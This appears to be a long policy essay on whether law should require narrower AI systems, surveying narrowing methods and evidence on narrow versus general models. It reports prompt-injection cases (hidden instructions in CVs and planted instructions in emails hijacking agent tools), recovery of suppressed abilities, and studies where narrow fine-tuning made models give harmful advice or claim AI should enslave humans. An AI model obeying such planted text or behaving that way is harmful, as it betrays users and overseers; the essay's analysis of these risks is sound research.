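A law requiring narrower models may not be a suitable way to prevent discrimination in hiring. A small model trained on a firm's past decisions can learn to prefer the kind of people the firm used to hire. The law would also be unnecessary for that aim, because testing models for discrimination addresses the problem directly and lets a firm keep its general-purpose model if the model passes.

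Hidden instructions in CVs give the state a better argument for requiring a narrower model. Limiting the tool's output to a score does not help, because a false score is what the applicant wants. Testers can only try the tricks they know, and a recruiter may never notice that an unsuitable applicant scored well. A conventional scoring model does not follow instructions written in a CV, although an applicant can still fill the CV with favourable keywords. If trials showed that such a model was harder to manipulate overall, the three other safeguards would not be equally effective alternatives to requiring it.

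Even then, the state would have to consider a milder rule that sets a maximum rate of successful manipulation and lets recruiters meet it with any model. If the tests were good enough, this standard would protect employers and honest applicants just as well as requiring narrower models, and would restrict companies less. The state could answer that nobody can test for tricks that applicants have not invented yet. An EU court might accept that answer because legislators have some discretion over technical questions, but a city in Montana would have to prove that claim.

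A mandate is probably most justified where one failure could do severe and permanent damage. The water company could isolate and monitor its pump agent, but an alarm that sounds after the pumps have failed is less effective than a system that could not have attacked the network. If the optimisation program schedules the pumps just as well, the company loses little by using it. A regulator could reasonably require the program unless the company showed that the agent did something important that the program could not. This would shift the burden of proof to the company only where an error would be very harmful.

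### A rule for every use

A general rule requiring every company and person to use the least capable adequate model for any task would be hard even to apply. The council knows it wants to sort letters, but someone who opens a chatbot may ask about a rash, then a recipe, then a lease. The chatbot has no single purpose to compare the model with, unless that purpose is to answer whatever the user asks, which only a general-purpose model can do.

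The rule might also do little for safety. Providers would keep training general-purpose models for everyone who could show a need, so a criminal could still steal one, download one or lie about the task to get access. Users could also turn to suppliers abroad, as the German reactor's operators did, and software is easier to move across borders than uranium.

Rules for the providers of the most capable models would restrict far fewer people than a general rule requiring narrower models. A government could require those providers to test for dangerous abilities, limit access to the riskiest functions and monitor for misuse, without restricting the person with the recipe. For crimes that depend on such a model, these measures would probably work at least as well as millions of decisions about whether a task needed it. If so, the general rule would fail the necessity step. In Europe it would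 also be open to comparison with the indiscriminate filtering order in *Scarlet Extended*, and in the United States it would restrict people who only wanted to ask a question.

Supporters could reply that provider rules leave capable models inside millions of ordinary products, and a fault that nobody tested for could appear in all of them at once. Provider rules may therefore be less effective than the general rule against such a fault. At the balancing step, the state would then have to explain why a remote risk from a recipe assistant justified restricting everyone who used one.

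## How a system can be made narrower

A law that favors narrower models, like any necessity test, depends on a narrower model existing or being possible to build. Some engineering methods keep a model from acquiring an ability, some try to remove the ability afterwards, and others leave it in place and restrict its use. Siddiqui and colleagues group the methods into data, learning and system layers.

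### Choosing the training data

The council's trained classifier is the simplest case because it has learned only from sorted letters and so has no other abilities to remove or suppress. The main costs are the labelled letters and the staff time to maintain the software.

This is true only if the model is trained from scratch. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers now typically make specialised models by fine-tuning general ones. A letter sorter built that way might return only twelve labels but still contain most of the language model it was built from.

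Some narrow skills may also be very hard to learn on their own. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial puzzle. A network receives a string of 64 zeros and ones, along with four switches. Each switch stands for the simple task of reporting whether four particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four switches are on, the network has to report this for all sixteen positions together.

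The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple jobs and the combined job, and 27 of them learned the combined job, typically within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the combined job only, and none learned it within two billion examples. This is probably because a network trained on the mixture can work out four small answers and then combine them, while the others have no intermediate steps to build on.

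Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a large body of text. Sorting letters by department probably does not require learning simpler skills that build on one another. But a model might need such skills to work out which of the council's legal duties a letter about damp raises. If so, a model trained only on letters about damp could fail where a broadly trained one succeeds.

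With filtering, the provider still trains a general model but leaves one subject out of its data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. This filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

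The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version of a test of this knowledge, but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also withstood deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models protected after training.

However, the filtered models could still use information they were given. They answered well when the researchers supplied the summary of a biology paper along with a question about it. Filtering therefore offers less protection if the deployed system can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also take advantage of this by connecting the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

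Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, and the researchers saw no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests of biology and other subjects. None of these experiments used a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

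Filtering would leave the council with a general-purpose model rather than a letter sorter, because a model that has never read about medicine can still translate and write software. It might also sort letters worse, because residents write about their illnesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps people develop vaccines or defend computer networks, so removing all of it would make models much less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues add that a model may be able to work out some of the missing information from the harmless facts that remain.

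### Shrinking or editing a trained model

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The council could use a general-purpose model once to label its old letters, then train a classifier on the labelled letters. That would save staff most of the labelling, although residents' letters would still pass through the general-purpose model during development. A student trained from scratch on only letters and labels has little opportunity to learn anything else.

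The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation into specialised models as an exploratory method. Developers would have to build and maintain a separate model for each use, and it is unclear how reliably the method keeps harmful abilities out.

Pruning deletes parts of a network that somebody has already trained. To choose the parts, Michaud and colleagues measure how much the network's average error on the wanted task changes when they switch off a neuron n:

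score(n) = | error with n − error without n |.

They then delete the neurons with the lowest scores. This would produce a narrow model almost automatically if each skill had its own neurons, but in the networks trained on the odd-or-even puzzles, different skills often shared neurons. When the researchers cut a network down as far as they could while preserving one skill, part of an unwanted skill often survived.

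They got better results by first training the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty for size. The network then had to minimise

error + λ × (‖θ₁‖ + ‖θ₂‖ + …),

where ‖θ₁‖ is the overall size of the weights attached to the first neuron, and λ sets how heavily size counts. This pushes a neuron's weights towards zero unless the wanted skill needs them. After this treatment and pruning, the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

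Results for an actual language model were less clear. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to specialise in Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning followed by retraining worked better than distillation or training from scratch. But after retraining, removing random parts of the network had worked about as well as removing the lowest-scoring parts, so the scores had evidently not located a set of "Python" neurons. The researchers did not test what else the pruned models could do, so their results don't show whether pruning made the models narrower as well as smaller.

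*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose in advance where a network will store a subject, so that nobody has to search for it later. The researchers reserve some parameters for biology and let articles labelled as biology change only those parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering the training data did, for the same level of other knowledge. It required about 6 per cent more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge.

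Reserving parameters has an advantage over filtering when documents are mislabelled. If a filter misses an unlabelled biology article, the whole model learns from it. With reserved parameters, such articles still mostly change the reserved part, which the developer later deletes. Labelling mistakes are common. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in O'Brien's study catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

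Unlearning tries to erase a subject or behaviour after the model has learned it, usually through further training, so the provider doesn't have to train a new model. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that success is hard even to define, because the developer wants to erase a whole ability but has only a few examples of it. Suppressed or unlearned capabilities can sometimes return, so a regulator would be wise to treat unlearning as suppression unless the provider has strong evidence that the capability is gone.

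### A dial inside the model

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes language models whose internal capacity the deployer can set for each request. This extends least privilege, the security rule that users and programs should have only the permissions they need, to the computation inside the model.

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers that it multiplies with its input. Rauba and colleagues rewrite a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order and use only the first g of them:

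W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g.

A low g permits fewer computations, and the highest g restores the full model. Software examines each request and sets g to keep the average as low as possible while the system still reaches a required level of performance. This is close to a mathematical necessity test, with a performance requirement like the council's target of sorting at least 90 per cent of letters correctly. But g measures computation, which may have little to do with how far a system intrudes on anyone's rights.

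In one test, a model with a billion parameters had to judge whether sets of brackets matched. It still solved easy examples at moderate values of g but got worse at hard ones as g fell. Starting with a low g and raising it only when the model was uncertain reached the same accuracy with a lower average g, though some requests required running the model more than once. In a model half that size, the researchers lowered scores on chemistry questions, or on chemistry and biology together, while scores in other subjects held up.

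The models were small and the tests simple. Rauba and colleagues also say that their method does not guarantee safety by itself and that users may be able to recover suppressed abilities. The method restricts the model more deeply than a filter on its answers does, but it still only suppresses abilities, because whoever controls the dial can restore them.

### Limiting inputs, outputs and tools

A deployer that cannot alter a model can still limit the system around it. Besides accepting only twelve labels, the council's software could send the restricted model only the text of a letter, without attachments or the sender's file. These measures leave the model unchanged and require little beyond ordinary programming.

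These limits vary in strength. Siddiqui and colleagues note that written instructions to a model are easy to get around, and that filters that use another model to check inputs or answers sometimes make mistakes. Fixed rules in ordinary software, like the twelve-label limit, can provide stronger guarantees.

For agents, the most important limits are on tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) tests software that controls which tools an agent can see at each step. An agent asked to summarise an email does not need a tool for deleting emails, so the software hides that tool. The software reveals a risky tool only if the task requires it and a trusted step, such as the user confirming a recipient, has authorised it.

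The researchers built a simulated office with 100 tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. For these 80 tasks, they hid malicious instructions in the simulated emails and files, worded in three ways, which gave 240 trials for each of seven commercial and open models. They compared their method with an existing filter that shows the tools a task needs next, regardless of their risk. With the existing filter, each model made the dangerous call in 25 per cent of trials. With the new method, no model made that call, and all seven completed every task that properly required a risky tool. The new method used about 17 per cent more text per task.

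The seven identical results reflect the available tools more than the models. Exactly 20 of the 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut, and a model cannot call a tool that the software withholds. This also makes the method attractive, because its protection does not depend on the model refusing.

Iyer and Babu found that the protection fails if text from an attacker can count as the user's approval. It also does not stop an agent from misusing a tool after receiving proper permission. Someone must label every tool by risk and decide how much weight to give that risk. At one poorly chosen setting, the software blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool.

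### What a regulator could check

| Method | What happens to unneeded abilities | Main cost | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained from scratch | Never learned | Labelled examples | Training data, starting point, possible outputs |
| Distillation into a new small model | Mostly never learned | A teacher model and examples | Origin of the teacher, the student and the data |
| Pruning | Some removed, some may survive | Retraining after the cuts | Performance outside the task |
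| Filtering | One subject largely never learned | Training a new model | Filter rules, samples of kept and removed data, comparison with an unfiltered model |
| Unlearning | Often only suppressed | Further training, possible side effects | Tests by specialists who try to recover the ability |
| Dial inside the model | Suppressed | Adapting the model, some repeated runs | Who can change the setting, tests at each setting |
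| Limits on inputs, outputs and tools | Still in the model | Programming and upkeep | Code, access lists, attempts to exceed the limits |

The checks on small models and on system limits mostly involve reading documents and code. The other checks rely on tests, and failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, nobody has yet developed an evaluation that can certify a capability's absence.

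Even an ordinary knowledge test can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original version of their four-option test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. A regulator who used the original test might have wrongly concluded that a model had learned the material filtered out of its training data.

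Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making an ability harder to recover is worthwhile even if perfect removal is impossible, since most attackers have limited resources. That is a good reason for a provider to use filtering or unlearning, but it does not justify certifying that the ability is gone. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers currently rely more on measures they apply after deployment, because they can implement and assess those more reliably.

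### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A deployer that fine-tunes a general model on one task may also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Researchers reported an example in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes it more fully. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code.

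About 20 per cent of the model's answers to a selected set of questions contained harmful advice, claims that AI should enslave humans or similar misbehaviour. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not misbehave in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the training answers matters more than the flawed code itself. Other teams produced similar effects with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. One team found that at least 75 per cent of the coding examples had to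 be insecure for the effect to appear, and that a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested different training schedules, none of which clearly improved the model's wider behaviour while teaching it the narrow task equally well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the spread as still contested. It pairs each harmful training set with a matching harmless one to separate misalignment from other effects of fine-tuning.

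These results show that fine-tuning on narrow data can have broad effects. They do not suggest that a model fine-tuned on correctly sorted letters would become malicious, since the models trained on secure code behaved normally. But if the council fine-tuned a model that could still write free text, tests of its sorting accuracy would not measure the rest of its behaviour. A classifier that can return only a label cannot give violent advice, although it can still choose the wrong label.

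Distillation can also transfer unwanted traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to prefer owls and then had it write number sequences. A student fine-tuned on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. When the teacher was misaligned, about 10 per cent of the student's answers were misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

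The effect appeared only when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if both start from the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher generally moves the student towards the teacher's other traits. A new classifier with a different design should therefore avoid this problem, but a small version of the teacher's base model might not. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the problem, so a regulator would need to know which base model the student started from.

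### Whether a single-task interface makes a general model narrow

Suppose a statute exempts narrow systems from some duty, and the council claims the exemption for its restricted general-purpose model. The council uses the model only for sorting, although it can do thousands of other jobs.

Relins and Birks, writing about public services, argue that the classification must depend on the model. Rauba and colleagues give a technical reason for that view, though they don't discuss legal categories. Filters and instructions leave an ability in the model's weights, where some inputs may still activate it. A legal status that depended on the council's own restriction could also disappear as soon as somebody lifted the restriction.

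The twelve labels also do not limit what information the model uses to choose among them. It may recognise a foreign surname or signs of mental illness in a letter and choose a label partly on that basis. That may matter little in letter sorting, but if the same model scored benefits claims, its wider knowledge could do serious harm even though its interface looks narrow.

The opposing view is that a model's capabilities matter only if users or attackers can reach them. Iyer and Babu's results support this for tools, because even a fully compliant model could not use a tool that the software withheld. The argument also works for text if the interface restricts the output enough. A choice among twelve labels carries at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits, far too few to contain instructions for a weapon. An attacker who wants the full model can usually rent or download it, and gains nothing by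 reaching it through the council's post-room system.

This second argument fails for many other single-task systems. A tool that summarises letters has to return free text, and a hidden instruction could change what it writes. Counting tasks would put the summariser and the sorter in the same category, although an attacker can do much more with the summariser.

The EU AI Act partly avoids the dispute by classifying the model and the system separately. That seems sensible, since the provider is responsible for what the model can do and the council for what its system allows. A statute that used a single classification for both could treat the sorter as narrow if ordinary software outside the model enforced the limit and the council had to seek a new assessment before relaxing it. The council would also have to test whether names, illnesses or other irrelevant details affect the labels the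 sorter assigns, because no restriction on the interface can prevent that.

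## Whether narrower systems do the same work as well

Under the necessity test, a narrow system can replace a general-purpose model only if it serves the purpose at least as well, which anyone with suitable test cases can measure. Comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 mostly favour narrow systems for predicting outcomes from tables of numbers and, if the developer has labelled examples, for sorting text into fixed categories. The results in medicine conflict.

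### Sorting text into categories

The usual narrow alternative for this job is an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that turns text into numbers. Developers fine-tune it on labelled examples to predict the right label. It has learned from a lot of general text, but it can't draft a letter or use a tool.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only instructions and sometimes a few examples. The scores below are macro F1, which is out of 100, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and weights every category equally.

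| Task | Training examples | Best encoder | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| News stories, 4 topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

Newer models have replaced both general models and might score higher. The encoders also had far more labelled examples than a council is likely to have. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found a similar split across 32 datasets in eight languages. Prompting a general model worked better for judging whether a text was positive or negative, but task-specific training worked better for the other tasks.

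Since September 2026 companies have also sold typed decision models, which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They need no training on the task and write no text, so they resemble a commercial version of the council's restricted general-purpose model. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the prediction methods in published papers with one of these models, Jev, and kept each paper's test data and scoring. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 where the original researchers had not trained their method on the task's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where they had. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard tasks, so Jev might succeed more often on a random sample.

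Jev most often fell short because the people who labelled the data had followed a convention that the label's name did not reveal. In one dataset, they used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, when 150 should have had it. A council is likely to have similar conventions. Staff might send every letter about damp to environmental health, even if the tenant asks only for a repair.

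Šuppa and Kopčan then gave each approach 500 training examples, plus a separate set for choosing the best version, and measured how much of the gap between untrained Jev and the published method it closed. A fine-tuned encoder closed 59 per cent of the gap in the median test. Jev closed 72 per cent after software used the examples to improve its questions. A general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same examples, closed 97 per cent.

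That last result complicates the case for narrow systems. Fine-tuning usually beats prompting, but with few labeled examples the most accurate system was a fine-tuned general-purpose model, which may keep many of its other abilities. A deployer required to use the encoder instead would lose some accuracy.

The number of labelled examples an encoder needs to overtake Jev varies widely. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found that an encoder needed 100 to 250 examples on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests. On another set of requests, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

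The training method also matters. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested systems that classify why one research paper cites another. Fully fine-tuned encoders beat the best prompted model on both datasets. Training only a small component on top of an unchanged encoder takes less compute, but the resulting systems did not reliably beat that model.

### A government agency that sorts letters

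*AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes the real deployment closest to the council's. A government agency receives letters in Russian, which the law divides into complaints, applications and proposals. On 1,500 test letters, individual staff members had chosen the right type 67 per cent of the time. A simple model that counts words got 72 per cent right, a small neural network called an LSTM 78 per cent, and a fine-tuned BERT encoder 82 per cent.

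The agency deployed the LSTM even though BERT was more accurate. The agency's data centre had no graphics processors, the LSTM was quicker to retrain, and staff checked every suggestion anyway. Average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to about 10, and staff now spend nearly all of that time checking.

A larger model might not have corrected many of the remaining errors. Almost half came from confusing complaints with applications, whose legal definitions overlap, so a letter that reports a broken lift and asks for its repair can be both.

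Beskorovainyi led the development of the commercial product that contains the classifier. The study is good evidence that a narrow system can be useful in a post room and can sort better than the staff, but Beskorovainyi did not test a large language model, so the study can't show whether a general-purpose model would have done better.

### Clinical questions and records

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature that many American doctors use.

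In the first, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system had written each answer. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored plus 25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about minus 2, and GPT-5.5 minus 21. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform, and the company ran the survey, although the researchers had no affiliation with it. On questions from a public benchmark, OpenEvidence's accuracy score was lower, at plus 14.

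The second study came from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and a rival specialist tool, UpToDate. The researchers used two public benchmarks and 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Twelve doctors graded the answers to those 100 questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stand by their results.

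Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU questions came from a ChatGPT system, while their own came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask the two tools different kinds of questions. One doctor told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do this, each kind of tool may have outperformed the other on the questions that its own users tend to ask.

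OpenEvidence is specialised, but it answers open questions in free text, which makes it broader than a letter classifier. Neither study measured what it could do outside medicine. Even if it were better than every general model, that would not show that a system with few abilities can answer doctors' questions.

Smaller medical models have a mixed record. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested models on text from real clinical practice and found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because they used older base models. But *From Small to Large* (2026) found that MedGemma 27B, a medical model, beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on medical questions. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) found mixed results across 150 simulated consultations. A specialised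 system called Doctorina scored highest on diagnosis, but Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead on what to do next.

### Predictions about people

A bank predicting who will default usually has a table with one row per customer and a record of which past customers defaulted. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) used 18 tables of this kind, including ones on credit card default, heart disease and staff turnover. 126 students in a graduate course asked two small general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, to predict the outcomes from a description of each row. Ding then calculated how many rows with known outcomes an ordinary statistical model needed to outperform the general-purpose models.

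In 86 per cent of the pairings of a table and a statistical method, a model trained only on the table's existing rows overtook the best general-purpose setup. Where researchers could observe the crossover, it typically came after the model had trained on about 6 per cent of the rows. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, won on every table but one. In predicting quantities such as house prices, the typical general-purpose setup did worse than guessing the average every time.

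Nano and mini are weak models by current standards, and Ding found that the more capable of the two did better. But *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) also reports that language models do significantly worse than simple traditional methods on 11 further tasks.

General models can compete with specialised ones when there are very few labelled examples to learn from. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) found that medium and large language models given no labelled examples did about as well as a specialised tabular model given 16. A lender with thousands of closed accounts has far more examples to learn from.

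Simple models are also common in practice. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression, which adds up a few factors, each with a fixed weight. This suggests that a narrow alternative is nearly always available for such decisions, though it may be inaccurate or unfair, and the prediction may be one that nobody should make.

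For weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, people normally want a narrow system already, so a necessity test would change little in these fields. GraphCast, AlphaFold and their successors were each trained on scientific data to make one kind of prediction. A general-purpose language model can run such a program or explain its output, but few scientists would use it in the program's place.

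### Cost, speed and energy

Encoders are much cheaper to run. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that processing a million film reviews would cost $12 to $33 with the encoders and $843 to $2,120 with the general models. The encoders were also faster on news stories, typically answering in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 1.4 seconds for the general models. On the longer film reviews, however, GPT-4o was faster than two of the three encoders.

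Whether the savings matter depends on volume. Suppose the council receives 100,000 letters a year, each about as long as a film review. At these prices, the general model would cost between $84 and $212 a year and the encoder no more than about $3. The difference would pay for a few hours of a developer's time. (Most of the £5,000 a year in the earlier invented example would therefore have to go on licences and support.) A social network that checks 100 million posts of that length a day would save at least $80,000 a day by using the encoder.

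Energy figures also favor narrower systems but are less certain. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an older comparison of 88 models on ten tasks, in which task-specific models used significantly less energy than general-purpose models that generate text. In *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM* (2025), energy per request rose almost in proportion to model size.

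Energy use can depend as much on the length of the answer as on the model. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that answers to problem-solving questions used about 25 times as much energy as conversational ones, mainly because they were longer. A model that returns one department name generates very little text, unless it reasons at length first.

According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), some published figures also overstate real energy use by 4 to 20 times because they ignore ordinary efficiency measures, such as processing many requests together. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a more useful measure for agents: the energy used in all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of goals achieved. A small model that needs five attempts may use more energy than a large one that succeeds on the first.

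### Building and maintaining a narrow system

Building a classifier for a simple sorting task can be a small project. Šuppa and Kopčan used between 876 and 1,500 labelled examples per task, including the examples used to choose the best version, and the encoder needed less than half an hour on a graphics processor. At one minute per letter, labelling 1,500 letters would take one person 25 hours.

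Getting the labels right is harder. In Beskorovainyi's agency, staff had chosen the wrong type for a third of the test letters, and three experts had to correct the labels. If a council trained a classifier on its post room's past decisions, the classifier would learn the mistakes in them. If the council also used those decisions to test the classifier, it would count some correct answers as errors.

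Both systems need maintenance after launch. If the council creates a thirteenth department, the classifier needs example letters for that department, while the restricted general-purpose model may need only another line in its instructions. Beskorovainyi's agency gets new examples from staff corrections, but only because its software logs them. A small council may have nobody who can retrain a model, even if it could pay someone to build one.

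A rented model also needs attention, because its output can change. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed. The vendor can also alter the model at any time, whereas a classifier on the council's own computers stays the same until somebody retrains it.

A narrow system costs far more to build if no suitable base model exists. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) describes ConfliBERT, an encoder that its developers trained from scratch on a specially collected library of texts about armed conflict, using clusters of graphics processors. Meher instead fine-tuned a free general encoder for the same task in about four hours on one processor. Few organisations could afford to train an encoder from scratch, though many could afford to fine-tune one.

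### Why a higher score may not settle the legal question

Overall accuracy can hide failures in rare cases. Meher compared how well the two encoders classified reports of terrorist attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT's overall accuracy was 79 per cent and the cheaper encoder's was 75 per cent. They were almost equal on bombings, but on hijackings, which made up 0.4 per cent of cases, ConfliBERT's F1 score was 0.70 and the cheaper encoder's was 0.37.

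The choice of measure can reverse the result. Meher also gave 2,000 of the reports to general models without training them for the task. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 66 per cent correctly, 10 points less than the cheaper encoder. Yet its macro F1 was slightly higher, at 0.60 against 0.58, because that measure gives hijackings as much weight as bombings. General models don't always do better on rare or difficult categories, though. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) classified Reddit users' responses to misinformation and found that trained models had their greatest advantage on responses that expressed belief in it, which untrained models did worst on.

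Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 letters to the council mention a child at risk. If one system recognises 90 of them and another recognises 50, and they do equally well on the rest, their overall accuracy differs by only 0.4 percentage points. A court that looked only at overall accuracy would probably call them equally effective. The council should report separate results for the letters where a mistake would do most harm, and test enough of those letters to get a reliable figure.

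A system can also be good enough without being the best. In Beskorovainyi's agency, the LSTM was less accurate, so staff had to correct more of its suggestions, but they would have checked every letter with either model. The LSTM may be equally effective if the purpose is to help staff sort letters, but probably not if it is to sort them without staff.

Human checking is hard to assess. When staff later audited the live system, they judged more than 95 per cent of its classifications correct, but they could see its answers as they decided. Beskorovainyi warns against comparing this figure with the earlier 78 per cent, partly for that reason and partly because the agency had retrained the model.

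Results also go out of date quickly. *GastroGPT* reports that a specialised model for digestive diseases beat GPT-4, Bard and an early version of Claude. Hospitals now choose among much newer models, so that result is weak evidence about their options. Even Meher's comparison, from March 2026, came out six months before Jev. A deployer should therefore record the date and version of every system it tests.

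Independent tests are scarce, and a vendor's own tests may miss faults that appear in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on a diagnosis the doctor had made.

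A different weakness of public benchmarks is that general models may have seen the questions and answers during training, a concern reviewers raised about the NYU study. The council can avoid both problems by testing the candidate systems on its own recent letters, with correct labels that neither vendor has seen.

### When a narrow alternative is usually available

A regulator could reasonably presume that a narrow alternative exists when three conditions hold:

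- The possible answers are fixed in advance.
- Next year's inputs will look much like last year's.
- The deployer has, or can cheaply obtain, about a thousand correctly labelled cases.

The deployer could rebut the presumption with a test on its own cases, including the rare ones. A thousand labels is a rough figure, since Iqbal and colleagues found that some tasks needed 250 and others more than 2,500.

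The presumption holds even when a task has a long list of possible answers. On all five of Šuppa and Kopčan's test sets with more than 300 possible labels, the trained method beat the untrained model. On one, which has 1,154 possible codes for reports about medical devices, Jev scored 33 and the trained method 54. Training supplies examples of how people use such codes, and without it a model has only their names to work from.

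| Purpose | Is a narrow alternative likely? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send letters to twelve departments | Yes | Fixed answers and many past letters |
| Assign codes to device reports | Yes, with labelled reports | Training teaches the coding conventions |
| Predict loan defaults | Yes | The lender knows past outcomes |
| Answer doctors' questions | A specialised model, but seldom a narrow one | Open questions and free-text answers |
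| Search an archive once for an unusual theme | Seldom | Labelling could take longer than the search |
| Do forty small office jobs | Seldom for all of them | Forty models to build and maintain |

The last row describes what is probably the most common reason for buying a general-purpose model. At 500 training labels per job, forty jobs would need 20,000 labels, and some jobs might arise only twice a year. Even if a narrow system could do each job, it would be unreasonable to expect a small office to build all forty. But if one large job accounts for most of the personal data the office processes, the office should not be able to use that argument for that job.

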